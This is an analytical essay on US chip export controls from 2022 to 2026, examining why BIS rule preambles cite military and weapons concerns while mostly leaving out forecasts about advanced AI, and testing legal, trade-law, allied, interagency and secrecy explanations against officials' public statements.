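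The rule's subject may have mattered more than either. China's army is reason enough to restrict sales to China, but it's a less obvious reason to require a license for a shipment to Poland, and it doesn't require BIS to explain what a model weight is. BIS needed an argument about AI itself because it was regulating AI models and where companies could train them. It argued that any export, even to a trusted buyer in an allied country, raises the risk of theft or diversion.

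The preamble was also unusually positive about AI, describing its benefits for medicine, education and climate. BIS cited these benefits to explain why it was creating exceptions for trusted buyers. In a fact sheet released the same day, the White House named much the same dangers as BIS but added the more commercial aim that the world's AI should run "on American rails."

### American leadership as a reason to sell

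In its preambles, BIS mostly appealed to American leadership in order to limit or relax its controls.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had tried "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade," then paraphrased ECRA's leadership clause. In January 2025, it cited the clause to argue that American developers may need to build large clusters and store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. BIS used this forecast about the AI industry to justify exceptions to the controls. Elsewhere in the preamble, it treated the danger of China obtaining the best models as a matter of diversion and misuse.

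BIS justified its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips almost entirely by appealing to American leadership in AI. In the Federal Register (2026), it said it was moving to case-by-case review to secure the "national security benefits" of that leadership, but it didn't explain how selling more powerful chips to China would produce those benefits. Supporters of such sales often argue that the revenue pays for American research and that Chinese developers will otherwise switch to Chinese chips. BIS made neither argument, though either would have required it to make a prediction.

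Most of the reasons BIS did give concern the conditions on sales. It said the conditions should keep the buyer's country from exceeding the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States in advanced computing, and should stop exports from using up factory space needed for American orders. The first aim sets a relative standard, so China could become much better at training AI as long as the United States stayed ahead. Someone who expected AI to make weapons of mass destruction easier to build would find this standard too weak, since a country behind the United States could still build them.

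When BIS made the H200 easier to sell, it neither repeated nor withdrew its 2022 claim that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons. BIS had made that claim when it restricted chips such as Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the H200's processing performance. It may have thought that the rule's new security conditions dealt with the problem. For example, applicants must show that the Chinese buyer will screen its customers, and must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. But BIS didn't discuss how these measures would prevent misuse by China's own government.

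BIS cited the powers in sections 4812 and 4813 and the exemption from prior comment as its legal authority, but none of the purposes in section 4811. The preamble contained no forecasts, but it also didn't mention the army, weapons or surveillance.

BIS had a procedural reason to mention national security in the H200 rule, even though the rule made it easier to sell chips to a rival. A January 2025 executive order generally requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. BIS wrote that the H200 rule was exempt because "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security." An administration can therefore give agencies an incentive to justify rules in national security terms without relying on ECRA.

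### The November 2026 rule and its press release

The press release for the November 2026 rule is milder than the preamble. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention weapons or armies, or name China. The Bureau wrote that progress in cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible" to use American chips remotely, which is a claim about the recent past. It also repeated the government's commitment to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

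In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced models, and that those models can support military and intelligence activities. It gave the examples of more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation." It didn't say which of these a model could already help with, or when one might help with the rest.

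BIS's concern is clearer from the exemptions than from the list. A data center doesn't need a license to run "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for an online shop, because they "do not pose the same national security threat." The rule otherwise applies to any company headquartered in China that rents enough computing power. A Chinese company training a tutoring model for schoolchildren would be covered even if it had no military customers. BIS was restricting the ability to train powerful general models, and it justified the restriction by citing the military uses such models could have.

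The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the purpose more broadly. It places the rule in an effort, going back to 2022, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) with "military and civilian purposes." It sees consequences for the economic struggle between the two countries as well as the military one, but BIS's opening reasons don't mention economic rivalry. The firm's account may be closer to how officials think, or it may just reflect how the controls look to the companies subject to them.

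BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," since Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the same chips. The extension was larger than the phrase suggests, because BIS had long treated the supply of computing power through the cloud as outside its regulations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Still, presenting a rule as an extension saves work, because the drafter can reuse the reasons for the earlier rule and needs a new argument only for what that rule didn't cover. Wording from 2022 can therefore remain in use long after people's expectations of AI have changed.

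The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it is a small test of one version of the hypothesis, that weapons language is merely a habit of BIS's lawyers. If that were so, a rule from other offices might have looked different. Its list of threats still begins with weapons of mass destruction, as it might have in 2022. The habit may be shared across the government, the two offices may have copied from earlier preambles, or BIS's lawyers may have edited the text before it came out.

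### Is "Super Intelligence" a forecast?

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. A reader could therefore take "Super Intelligence," or "SI," in the two November documents as the boldest prediction in any chip rule.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that "Super Intelligence" (SI) became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. Changing "SI" back to "AI" doesn't alter the meaning of BIS's reasons, because an "advanced SI semiconductor" is the kind of chip that BIS called an AI chip a year earlier.

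The term didn't yet include a test of capability. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That put the deadline at November 28, nine days after the rule took effect. If the definition required some level of ability, the term would become a claim about what AI can do, and BIS might have to show that a model met that level.

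The order itself is harder to treat as only a change in vocabulary, because its title, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, suggests that AI has entered a new stage. That suggestion came from the White House, and it applies to every agency that writes about AI, whether the subject is chip exports or weather forecasts. Anyone who searches federal rules for "super intelligence" to find out when officials began to expect it will see a sudden jump in the term's use in the autumn of 2026, but the jump will be weak evidence of what BIS expected.

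## What did officials say about future AI elsewhere?

Officials talked about future AI outside the rules, but the clearest claims that it motivated the chip controls date from 2025, more than two years after the first rule. A week before that rule came out in October 2022, one White House official publicly named large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, among the government's concerns. In the main public statements from that autumn, no official predicted what such models would be able to do, or when. When the head of BIS answered questions that October, he gave much the same military reasons as the rule's preamble. The published reasons differ from what some officials had in mind, but by less than the later interviews suggest.

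The four people who matter most are Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser for the whole term; Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's staff; Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who held several White House jobs dealing with AI; and Alan Estevez, who headed BIS from April 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview from late 2025, Buchanan described the controls as the project of a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021, including himself, Chhabra and three others. Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope," and other departments then slowly reviewed the proposal. Buchanan didn't say who wrote the preamble's opening reasons, so even the people closest to the policy may not know why it was worded that way.

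| Date | Speaker | Prediction about AI | Reason given for chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16, 2022 | Sullivan | Important over the coming decade | Keeping the largest possible lead |
| September 30, 2022 | Chhabra | None | Modeling, language models, weapons, technology leadership |
| October 27, 2022 | Estevez | None | Weapons, sensors, repression |
| January 13, 2025 | White House | Powerful AI could worsen several dangers, undated | Keeping rivals from training advanced AI |
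| January 14, 2025 | Estevez | Next models will help with cyberwarfare and biology | Impeding China's language models |
| March 2025 | Buchanan | Systems close to AGI within a few years | Slowing China and creating a lead |
| August 2025 | Sullivan | Transformative AI possible within a couple of years | Denying a rival an "input" to military and other advantages |
| September 2025 | Chhabra | Transformative AI likely within three years | Language models, with nuclear modeling easier to explain |
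| Late 2025 | Buchanan | Further progress from more computing power | Sound with or without AGI |

### Before the rule

Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) announced a new aim for export controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" ones such as advanced logic and memory chips.

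Sullivan justified that line by saying that the "strategic environment" had changed. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said that the idea of staying two generations ahead became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival plotting to fight it, but that it now had one. That argument would hold even if AI stopped improving, although an extra generation of chips is worth much more if AI is about to become decisive.

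Sullivan said of AI that progress in hardware, algorithms and data was producing discoveries in almost every science, creating economic growth and driving "advanced military modernization efforts." He expected computing, including AI, to be especially important over the coming decade, along with biotechnology and clean energy, without predicting any particular AI ability. He also cited Russia, where he thought export controls might wear down an enemy's forces over time.

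The speech did make the broader aim public. Kevin Wolf, the export control lawyer, called it "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Anyone who read the speech alongside the October preamble would have known that the White House wanted to do more than keep American chips out of particular weapons.

Chhabra came closer to discussing future AI on September 30, in a conversation transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). When the moderator asked whether the recent letters restricting Nvidia's chips were a one-off, Chhabra replied that a public rule with a fuller rationale usually follows such letters, and then previewed the rationale. He said the restrictions combined computing power with interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) because officials were thinking about large numbers of chips working together. They were concerned about what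 some countries "may be doing" with the chips in modeling, large language models and, "obviously, weapons development as well."

When BIS published the rule a week later, the reasons it gave at the start covered modeling and weapons but not language models. This is the best evidence of a gap, because Chhabra was speaking two months before ChatGPT made language models famous. But the evidence is weak, since Chhabra mentioned language models in only a few words of a spoken answer, and those words were about what countries might already be doing with the chips. The design of the restrictions isn't conclusive either, because training a large model and simulating a nuclear explosion both require many linked chips.

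### Military reasons outside the preamble

Estevez discussed the rule on October 27, 2022, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, CNAS, 2022). A researcher from the Carnegie Endowment said the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military, and asked whether BIS had weighed that. Estevez answered that national security would outweigh such concerns. He said BIS had aimed at the highest-end chips, which China might need for the best sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, for autonomous vehicles, and for the AI it was "already using to suppress their own population." He had no objection to China making chips for airbags. He said BIS's actions "are purely about national security."

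ECRA doesn't govern how an official answers a question at a think tank, so Estevez's answer is some evidence against the idea that the law produced the military language. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, where he ran logistics and helped buy weapons, and he told the audience he was "not an export control lawyer." Given that career, he may well have thought first of radar and missiles.

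But the head of an agency is also unlikely to contradict reasons the agency published three weeks earlier, so his answer isn't independent evidence of what others thought. His assistant secretary took the same position in a briefing BIS posted the next day, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). Kendler said the rule rested on national security and foreign policy interests, "not economic considerations," and pointed to the resources China was putting into modernizing its defenses.

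Officials kept this emphasis after ChatGPT's release. When BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported Kendler's view that they showed global leadership in regulating technologies with military applications. Kendler's comment and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's statement in the press release were both more traditional than the preamble, which now centered on AI models.

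### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 fact sheet

In October 2024 the White House made a general forecast about AI in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in which President Biden directed national security agencies to make better use of AI. The memorandum first says that predicting technological change "with certainty is impossible." It attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data. It says these trends showed "little sign of abating," so AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." The forecast doesn't specify a date or a level of ability.

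This wording bears on the legal hypothesis because a presidential memorandum to agencies doesn't have to fit ECRA's list of purposes, and an exporter has little reason to sue over its account of AI progress. Yet the memorandum's forecast is about as cautious as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, published less than three months later, where BIS also wrote that improvements "may continue." BIS cited the memorandum in that rule and could have taken the verb from it. Caution about predictions was evidently not limited to lawyers writing export controls. The memorandum also has a classified annex on rivals' use of AI, and officials may have been bolder there.

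In the fact sheet it released with the AI Diffusion Rule, the White House relied on present conduct even more than BIS did in the preamble. After naming much the same dangers as BIS, it added that countries of concern "actively employ AI" in this way today. Export control law did not require that sentence. The White House may have believed it, or may have thought that readers would find a current threat more convincing.

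The fact sheet is also unusually direct about the aim of the chip controls. The White House wanted to ensure that countries of concern could not use advanced chips sold abroad "to train advanced AI systems," while still allowing uses "from telecommunications to banking." This stated aim is to limit AI capability, and it does not mention the military. An official would want such a limit whether they expected AGI soon or only somewhat better software for hackers.

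### How Estevez's account changed

On January 14, 2025, the day after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Estevez spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, which published the transcript as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025). He predicted that the next generations of models, "not the models that are there today," would help with cyberwarfare and biological development. He gave no date, but he was definite that this would happen.

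Estevez then said that the controls BIS had imposed on chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022 had "all been about impeding" China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. When he defended the first of those controls in October 2022, he had talked about sensors, radar and guided weapons.

The two accounts are compatible, because he had mentioned AI in 2022 and in 2025 still listed military uses, such as command and control, targeting and logistics. But his emphasis had shifted from the uses of a chip to the models that developers train on it. He remarked that the first rule came before "the explosion of ChatGPT," after which everyone accepted that AI was "a real thing." The transcripts are consistent with two explanations for the shift. He may have worried about language models all along and could now say so to an audience that would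 understand, or he may have attached a concern he acquired in 2023 to a rule he issued in 2022.

### The strongest later claim

In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Chhabra gave the most direct account of a gap between the stated reasons for the chip controls and what officials were focused on. He said that when the controls took effect in 2022, "a big focus was LM development and views on where that was going" ("LM" presumably means language models). But the "easiest thing for people to understand at the time" was that computers used for nuclear modeling and weapons design contain such chips. He called that reason true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls."

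The last remark most undermines the preamble. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a country's AI industry, so a ban on mass sales is a clumsy way to stop it. The interviewer guessed that at most 2 percent of the chips were going directly to nuclear modeling or similar work, and Chhabra didn't dispute the figure. He argued instead that China's military would end up using commercial AI too, so the government had to accept some harm to ordinary users. On his account, officials worried about military uses of both AI models and simulations, but told the public mostly about the simulations.

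Chhabra attributed the choice to what people could understand and didn't mention the law. He also didn't say that anyone in 2022 expected AGI. The phrase "where that was going" could mean AGI by 2030, or just language models that write better computer viruses.

People often cite Buchanan's 2025 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, for the stronger claim, partly because of its title. In it, he predicted "extraordinarily capable" systems within a couple of years, quite likely during President Trump's term. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that AI could do almost every cognitive task within four years, but he expected something close. He said the trend lines he had seen in the White House "looked very clear."

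When Klein asked about export controls, Buchanan said part of their appeal was that chips are a "choke point" where the United States could slow China down and gain a lead. He personally wanted to use the lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China. In defending the controls, he did not claim that a forecast like his had produced the October 2022 rule, though anyone who expects very powerful AI has an obvious reason to want such a policy. His own forecast was about the years after March 2025. He said the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office, which could describe the purpose of the controls in 2022 or a use they turned out to have later.

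### Officials who say the rule didn't depend on AGI

About nine months later, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." He said the government had justified them by citing nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses that existed before "really powerful AI systems," and that everything in that justification was "completely true." He thought the controls were long overdue even if AGI never came.

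In the same interview, Buchanan explained why he had personally pushed for the controls. In 2020, researchers who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more computing power. That paper and the language model GPT-3, also released that year, gave him and others heading into the administration "conviction" about the importance of computing power. When they arrived in 2021, he had several hypotheses about AI that he "couldn't prove to anyone."

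These statements are consistent, because a reason can be good enough to justify a policy without being the reason someone wanted it. An official might want to restrict a hypothetical X1 chip because of the AI systems it could train by 2030, and still tell Congress truthfully that weapons laboratories use it today. Buchanan vouched for the kind of statement made to Congress in this example. He didn't say that nuclear modeling was his own motive, and his account of how his thinking developed suggests it wasn't.

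Sullivan, who had to be persuaded, gave a more conventional account. In an August 2025 interview on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host suggested that the case for the controls had kept shifting, from denying China cutting-edge military uses to denying it the best AI models to giving it fewer AI workers. Sullivan said the "original impetus" was simply that the United States shouldn't give a serious competitor an input for "its national security advantage," whether the competitor would use it in a weapons system or to build "super powerful AI." He said language models then made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard," meaning the small set of technologies they wanted to control.

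Sullivan seems to say that language models influenced the policy only after it began, while Chhabra says they influenced it at the start. Each may be right about his own reasons. Chhabra's team could have proposed the controls because of where AI was heading, and Sullivan, who told the host he wasn't a technical expert on chips or AI, could have approved them because he didn't want to arm a rival.

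Sullivan was also less sure than Buchanan about the future. He took the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years "very seriously" as national security adviser and thought policy had to allow for it, but he rejected the idea that it was certain even by 2030. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, from late 2025, he complained that governments and companies were basing AI strategy on "a lot of hidden assumptions." He said that a world close to AGI calls for different choices from one where progress is slow and uneven, and that people weren't working out how confident they were in either. If that was also true in 2022, when far fewer officials followed AI, BIS may have had no agreed forecast to leave out of its stated reasons.

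### The problem of hindsight

The later interviews may overstate how much officials expected AI to improve. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2025, and officials who remember expecting this look farsighted. Buchanan said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up." People also tend to misremember their old opinions as closer to their current ones, so an official can exaggerate without meaning to.

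Chhabra had a further interest because by 2025 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic. The company makes language models and campaigns for export controls, and it benefits if people think such models were always a matter of national security. The interviews are also a selective sample, since podcasts about AI invite former officials who care about AI. Interviewers rarely talk to the people at the Defense, Energy and State Departments who reviewed the rule, some of whom may have cared only about weapons.

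Former officials can also have an incentive not to claim foresight. Buchanan had cause to insist that the published reasons were true, because calling them a cover story would have meant accusing his own administration of misleading the public. Chhabra's concession about scale is more convincing because he didn't need to offer it and it makes the policy he helped build easier to criticize.

The best check is to compare the memories with what the same people said at the time. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, so he held that belief before the rule. Chhabra's remark at Brookings shows that he was thinking about language models a week before the rule. Neither record shows that language models mattered more than weapons to the officials who approved the rule, or that anyone in 2022 expected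 AGI by a particular year. The only evidence for those two claims is later recollection, which is vague about when people expected AGI.

### What internal records could add

Drafts of the 2022 preamble would be the most useful evidence. If a lawyer deleted a paragraph about future language models from an early draft and cited ECRA in a note, that would strongly support the legal hypothesis. A note from the State Department about how allies would react would support a different explanation. If no draft mentioned future models, we would know that nobody cut a forecast at the end, though the drafters might have left it out because they knew it would be cut.

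Memoranda to Sullivan would show the reasons officials gave each other. Some almost certainly exist, because Sullivan told ChinaTalk that his team had studied the risk of Chinese retaliation before imposing the controls, and the departments had to settle their disagreements somehow. The memoranda would still need careful reading, because a staff member trying to persuade a skeptical department would choose the arguments most likely to work on it, much as officials do when they write a preamble.

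No draft of the 2022 preamble and no internal memorandum about its reasons appears to be public. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, but confidential advice to the president can stay closed until 2037, and classified papers may stay closed longer. For now, people can only file Freedom of Information Act requests with BIS, which have limits.

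Executive Order 12866 may offer an easier route for some rules. It requires agencies to identify for the public the substantive changes between the draft they send for White House review and the rule they publish. BIS treated the 2022 rule as exempt from that review, so the order did not require it to identify the changes. The requirement did apply to the AI Diffusion Rule, but that is the rule in which BIS already wrote the most about future AI.

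## Why might a rule leave out a forecast?

BIS might leave a forecast about AI out of a chip rule for several reasons, only some of which involve ECRA. Drafters may have wanted reasons that they could defend under trade law or that allied governments could copy. The departments reviewing a draft may have agreed only on familiar language. Officials may have wanted to hide their views on AI from China, or they may have believed the military reasons they published. These explanations should produce different evidence, but there isn't enough in the public record to distinguish all of them.

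### How the law changed the 25% charge

The clearest example of export control law changing the form of a chip policy is the Trump administration's August 2025 agreement with Nvidia and AMD, under which the companies would hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. ECRA's licensing provision, section 4815 of Title 50, already barred the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§4815 Licensing*). The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), several former officials pointed to the fee ban, and a BIS official noted that the licenses themselves didn't spell out the deal.

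When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China for a 25% cut, the administration collected the money differently. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains the legal basis, which combines an import tariff with the BIS rule of January 2026:

1. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the country first.
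2. BIS also requires an American laboratory to test the chips before export, which gives the detour a purpose.
3. The President charges a 25% duty when the chips arrive. He relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.
4. He exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and most other domestic uses, so the duty may apply only to chips on their way abroad.
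5. He allows no "drawback," the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Presidents often rule out drawback for Section 232 tariffs, but here it means the government keeps the money.

The reasons Trump gave for the duty follow the import statute and have little to do with the bargain. In the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, he wrote that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign suppliers. He did not mention China or export licenses. The Congressional Research Service notes that a duty on chips imported solely for testing is arguably unrelated to that dependence. Trump had also announced the H200 arrangement two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report the duty is based on.

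Some direct evidence suggests that legal objections caused the change. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, helped question Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026. According to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026), Meeks said Teter had stopped the deal when it was first offered, calling it "illegal and unconstitutional," and that "they came up with a system to put in a regulation." The committee hasn't released the transcript, so this is one lawmaker's account of the testimony. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the charge, "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement. It's a regulation."

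The new form may still be illegal. "In connection with" is a broad phrase, and the Congressional Research Service thinks it arguably covers a fee that the government collects under another statute. A court could also treat the duty as an export tax, since most of the chips would probably never enter the United States without BIS's testing requirement. The administration's defenders can answer that the duty would not apply to chips made in the United States and might apply to some chips for domestic use. No court has interpreted ECRA's fee ban, and the companies that pay have little reason to ask for a ruling, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they sought company records rather than an end to the charge.

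This episode supports the idea that drafters match their reasons to the words of the statute. Section 232 directs officials to consider the production needed for "projected national defense requirements," and Trump wrote that American capacity was too low to meet "projected national defense needs." He included this forecast because the statute calls for one. Drafters following the same habit in a chip rule would write about military potential, as they seem to have done in 2022.

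ECRA may not be why the chip rules leave out forecasts. The Act bans license fees but not predictions, and no official who has discussed the rules in public has said that ECRA was the reason for leaving one out. Their silence is weak evidence, though, because nobody would have noticed if a lawyer had deleted a sentence from a draft in 2022. The charge drew attention from shareholders, former officials and congressional investigators because it involved a lot of money.

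### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

China challenged the first chip rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 12, 2022 (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*; the headline confuses the rule with a subsidy law). The case, DS615, gives the United States a reason to describe its controls in military terms. China argues that chips are mainly civilian goods and that Washington wants to preserve its technological lead. A preamble that predicted a decisive advantage for whichever country led in AI would have helped China make that argument.

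The dispute arises under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, under which countries may generally restrict exports only by taxing them. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the country's use of bans and quantitative limits to this prohibition. The United States therefore needs a GATT exception for almost any export control it adopts.

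*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the most relevant exception, Article XXI. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests." The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment," or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations." A country may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

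The United States maintains that Article XXI is "self-judging," meaning each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels, which hear disputes first, have rejected that view. The first such ruling came in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its security claim. According to the law firm ELP, the panel held that it could review the claim and that whether a measure fell into one of the listed categories was an objective question. It then accepted that relations between Russia and Ukraine had become an emergency, and Russia won. The panel also expected a country to explain its security interests well enough to show that they were genuine, and to explain more the further the situation was from war.

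Later panels have been harder on the United States. *The WTO's War on National Sovereignty Has Begun*, an opinion article in The National Interest, notes that the WTO ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs three days before China filed its chip complaint. In a law review article, Kim (2025) reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. The 2019 panel defined an emergency somewhat more broadly, to include heightened tension or crisis. But on Kim's reading, the United States would have trouble claiming an emergency with a country it still trades with and whose leader its president meets.

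The remaining trade-law wording concerns supplying a military establishment. Ikeda (2023) proposes judging such claims by how likely the goods are to reach a military, how militarily sensitive they are and how widely they serve other uses, and whether the country faces military tension. Suppose the United States restricts the imaginary X1 chip because China's navy uses it to find submarines. That reason would probably satisfy all of these criteria, although millions of civilian users would weaken it. A prediction that AI systems trained on the X1 will soon outperform most scientists has no stated link to a military. Trade law therefore favors military reasons more strongly than ECRA does, because ECRA also has clauses on foreign policy and technological leadership.

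However, a WTO ruling poses little risk to the United States. It has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so a losing party can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to a body that cannot hear it. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) describes an earlier security dispute, over American labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong, as in limbo for this reason. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, adds that WTO case law has not thoroughly explored the chip controls. A government that thinks Article XXI is self-judging also has less reason to justify a rule in its preamble.

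The timing is evidence against trade law as a major reason for leaving out forecasts. If officials were writing for a WTO panel, their preambles should have kept more strictly to military reasons after China complained. Instead, BIS softened its claims about present military use in its next big rule, and in January 2025, while the case was still open, it published its boldest predictions about AI. Trade lawyers may have commented on particular sentences, but they evidently did not keep forecasts out of the rules.

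### Reasons that allied governments could use

American officials wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls because companies in both countries make equipment that chip factories can't easily replace. Japanese and Dutch officials would have to justify those controls under their own laws. A preamble about missiles and nuclear weapons would help them do that, while a prediction about AGI might have made the policy look like an American gamble on a technology race.

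Export controls shared among allies have long depended on agreement about military danger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and its main European allies set up a coordinating committee, COCOM, in 1949 to restrict exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and added a committee for China in 1952. The United States did not rely on persuasion alone, since in 1951 Congress made compliance with American export controls a condition of foreign aid.

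Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now coordinates such controls, apply their own military test when they list dual-use items. An item must be a major or key element for developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether they can describe the item clearly enough to control it and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. A member could argue that AI chips meet the military test, but a general lead in science would not be enough.

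Dutch and Japanese export control laws are less narrowly focused on military uses. The European Union's export control regulation lets a member state restrict an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023, and when it explained its policy to parliament, it mentioned strategic dependence and Dutch technological leadership as well as military use. Japan's foreign trade law is about maintaining international peace and security. In 2023 Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls without naming China as the target, and its trade minister spoke of preventing military use. Military reasons were therefore the easiest for all three governments to share, though the Dutch could have accepted broader ones.

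If concern for allies explains the missing forecasts, BIS should have become more willing to predict once those allies had acted. That is roughly what happened. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, and BIS wrote much more about AI models in the preamble to its October rule. But ChatGPT also came out between the two American rules, and that alone could have led to the same change.

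The AI Diffusion Rule is harder to reconcile with this explanation. BIS needed goodwill from many countries for a worldwide licensing system and angered several by giving them a lower status, yet it wrote more about dangerous future AI than in any earlier rule. Sullivan had also said publicly in September 2022 that the United States wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Leaving a forecast out of the Federal Register three weeks later could hardly have hidden that ambition from allied diplomats, although it might have spared them from defending it.

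### What every department will accept

A chip rule's preamble has to satisfy people with different views of AI. When several departments review a draft, a process officials call clearance, any of them can object to a sentence, and the easiest solution is often to delete it or reuse wording that everyone has already approved. Reviewers can end up removing a forecast even if most of them agree with it and nobody thinks it is illegal.

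Clearance may also favor military reasons because the departments that review rules help decide license applications. ECRA requires the participation of "appropriate" agencies in these decisions, and the Congressional Research Service describes the Defense Department's role as key. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) likewise left each decision to "BIS and reviewing agencies." A Defense official can look for a buyer's links to China's navy but can't do much with a forecast of what AI may be able to do in five years.

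If interagency clearance explains why a rule leaves out a forecast, forecasts should appear once other agencies have published them, and officials should be bolder when speaking alone than in documents they approve together. The record fits both predictions fairly well. BIS took its 2025 warnings about AI largely from intelligence and homeland security assessments that did not exist in 2022. Chhabra mentioned language models at Brookings a week before the release of a preamble that left them out of its opening reasons. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which also had to suit many agencies, was cautious about the future even though ECRA did not govern it.

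Clearance is only part of the explanation. The published assessments were still available when BIS wrote the January 2026 rule on the H200, yet it used neither their warnings nor the weapons language it had relied on since 2022. If BIS had been repeating that language out of habit, it should have kept doing so when the policy changed. But BIS was now explaining why it would let China buy more powerful chips, and the old reasons would have made that harder to defend.

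New testimony about the H200 sales shows how messy a clearance process can be. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for the sales around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with several US agencies to present the Chinese companies' position.

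Businesses can therefore influence a text that is supposed to restrain them. But Teter was describing the conditions of sale, which cost buyers money or limited what they could do with the chips. Buyers would care much less about how BIS described the future of AI, so his account is poor evidence about who would cut a forecast.

### Secrecy and signals to China

Officials may also have had a forecast they could not publish. For example, an intelligence agency might have concluded in 2022 that China planned to use large AI models for a particular weapon, and publishing that could have exposed a source. If so, we would expect hints elsewhere of a fuller justification, and there are some. BIS has said it explains its controls to industry advisers partly in closed sessions, and Biden's memorandum on AI has a classified annex.

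Secrecy can more easily explain why a rule leaves out a fact about China than why it leaves out a prediction about AI, because in 2022 BIS could have cited public research on scaling laws without revealing anything secret.

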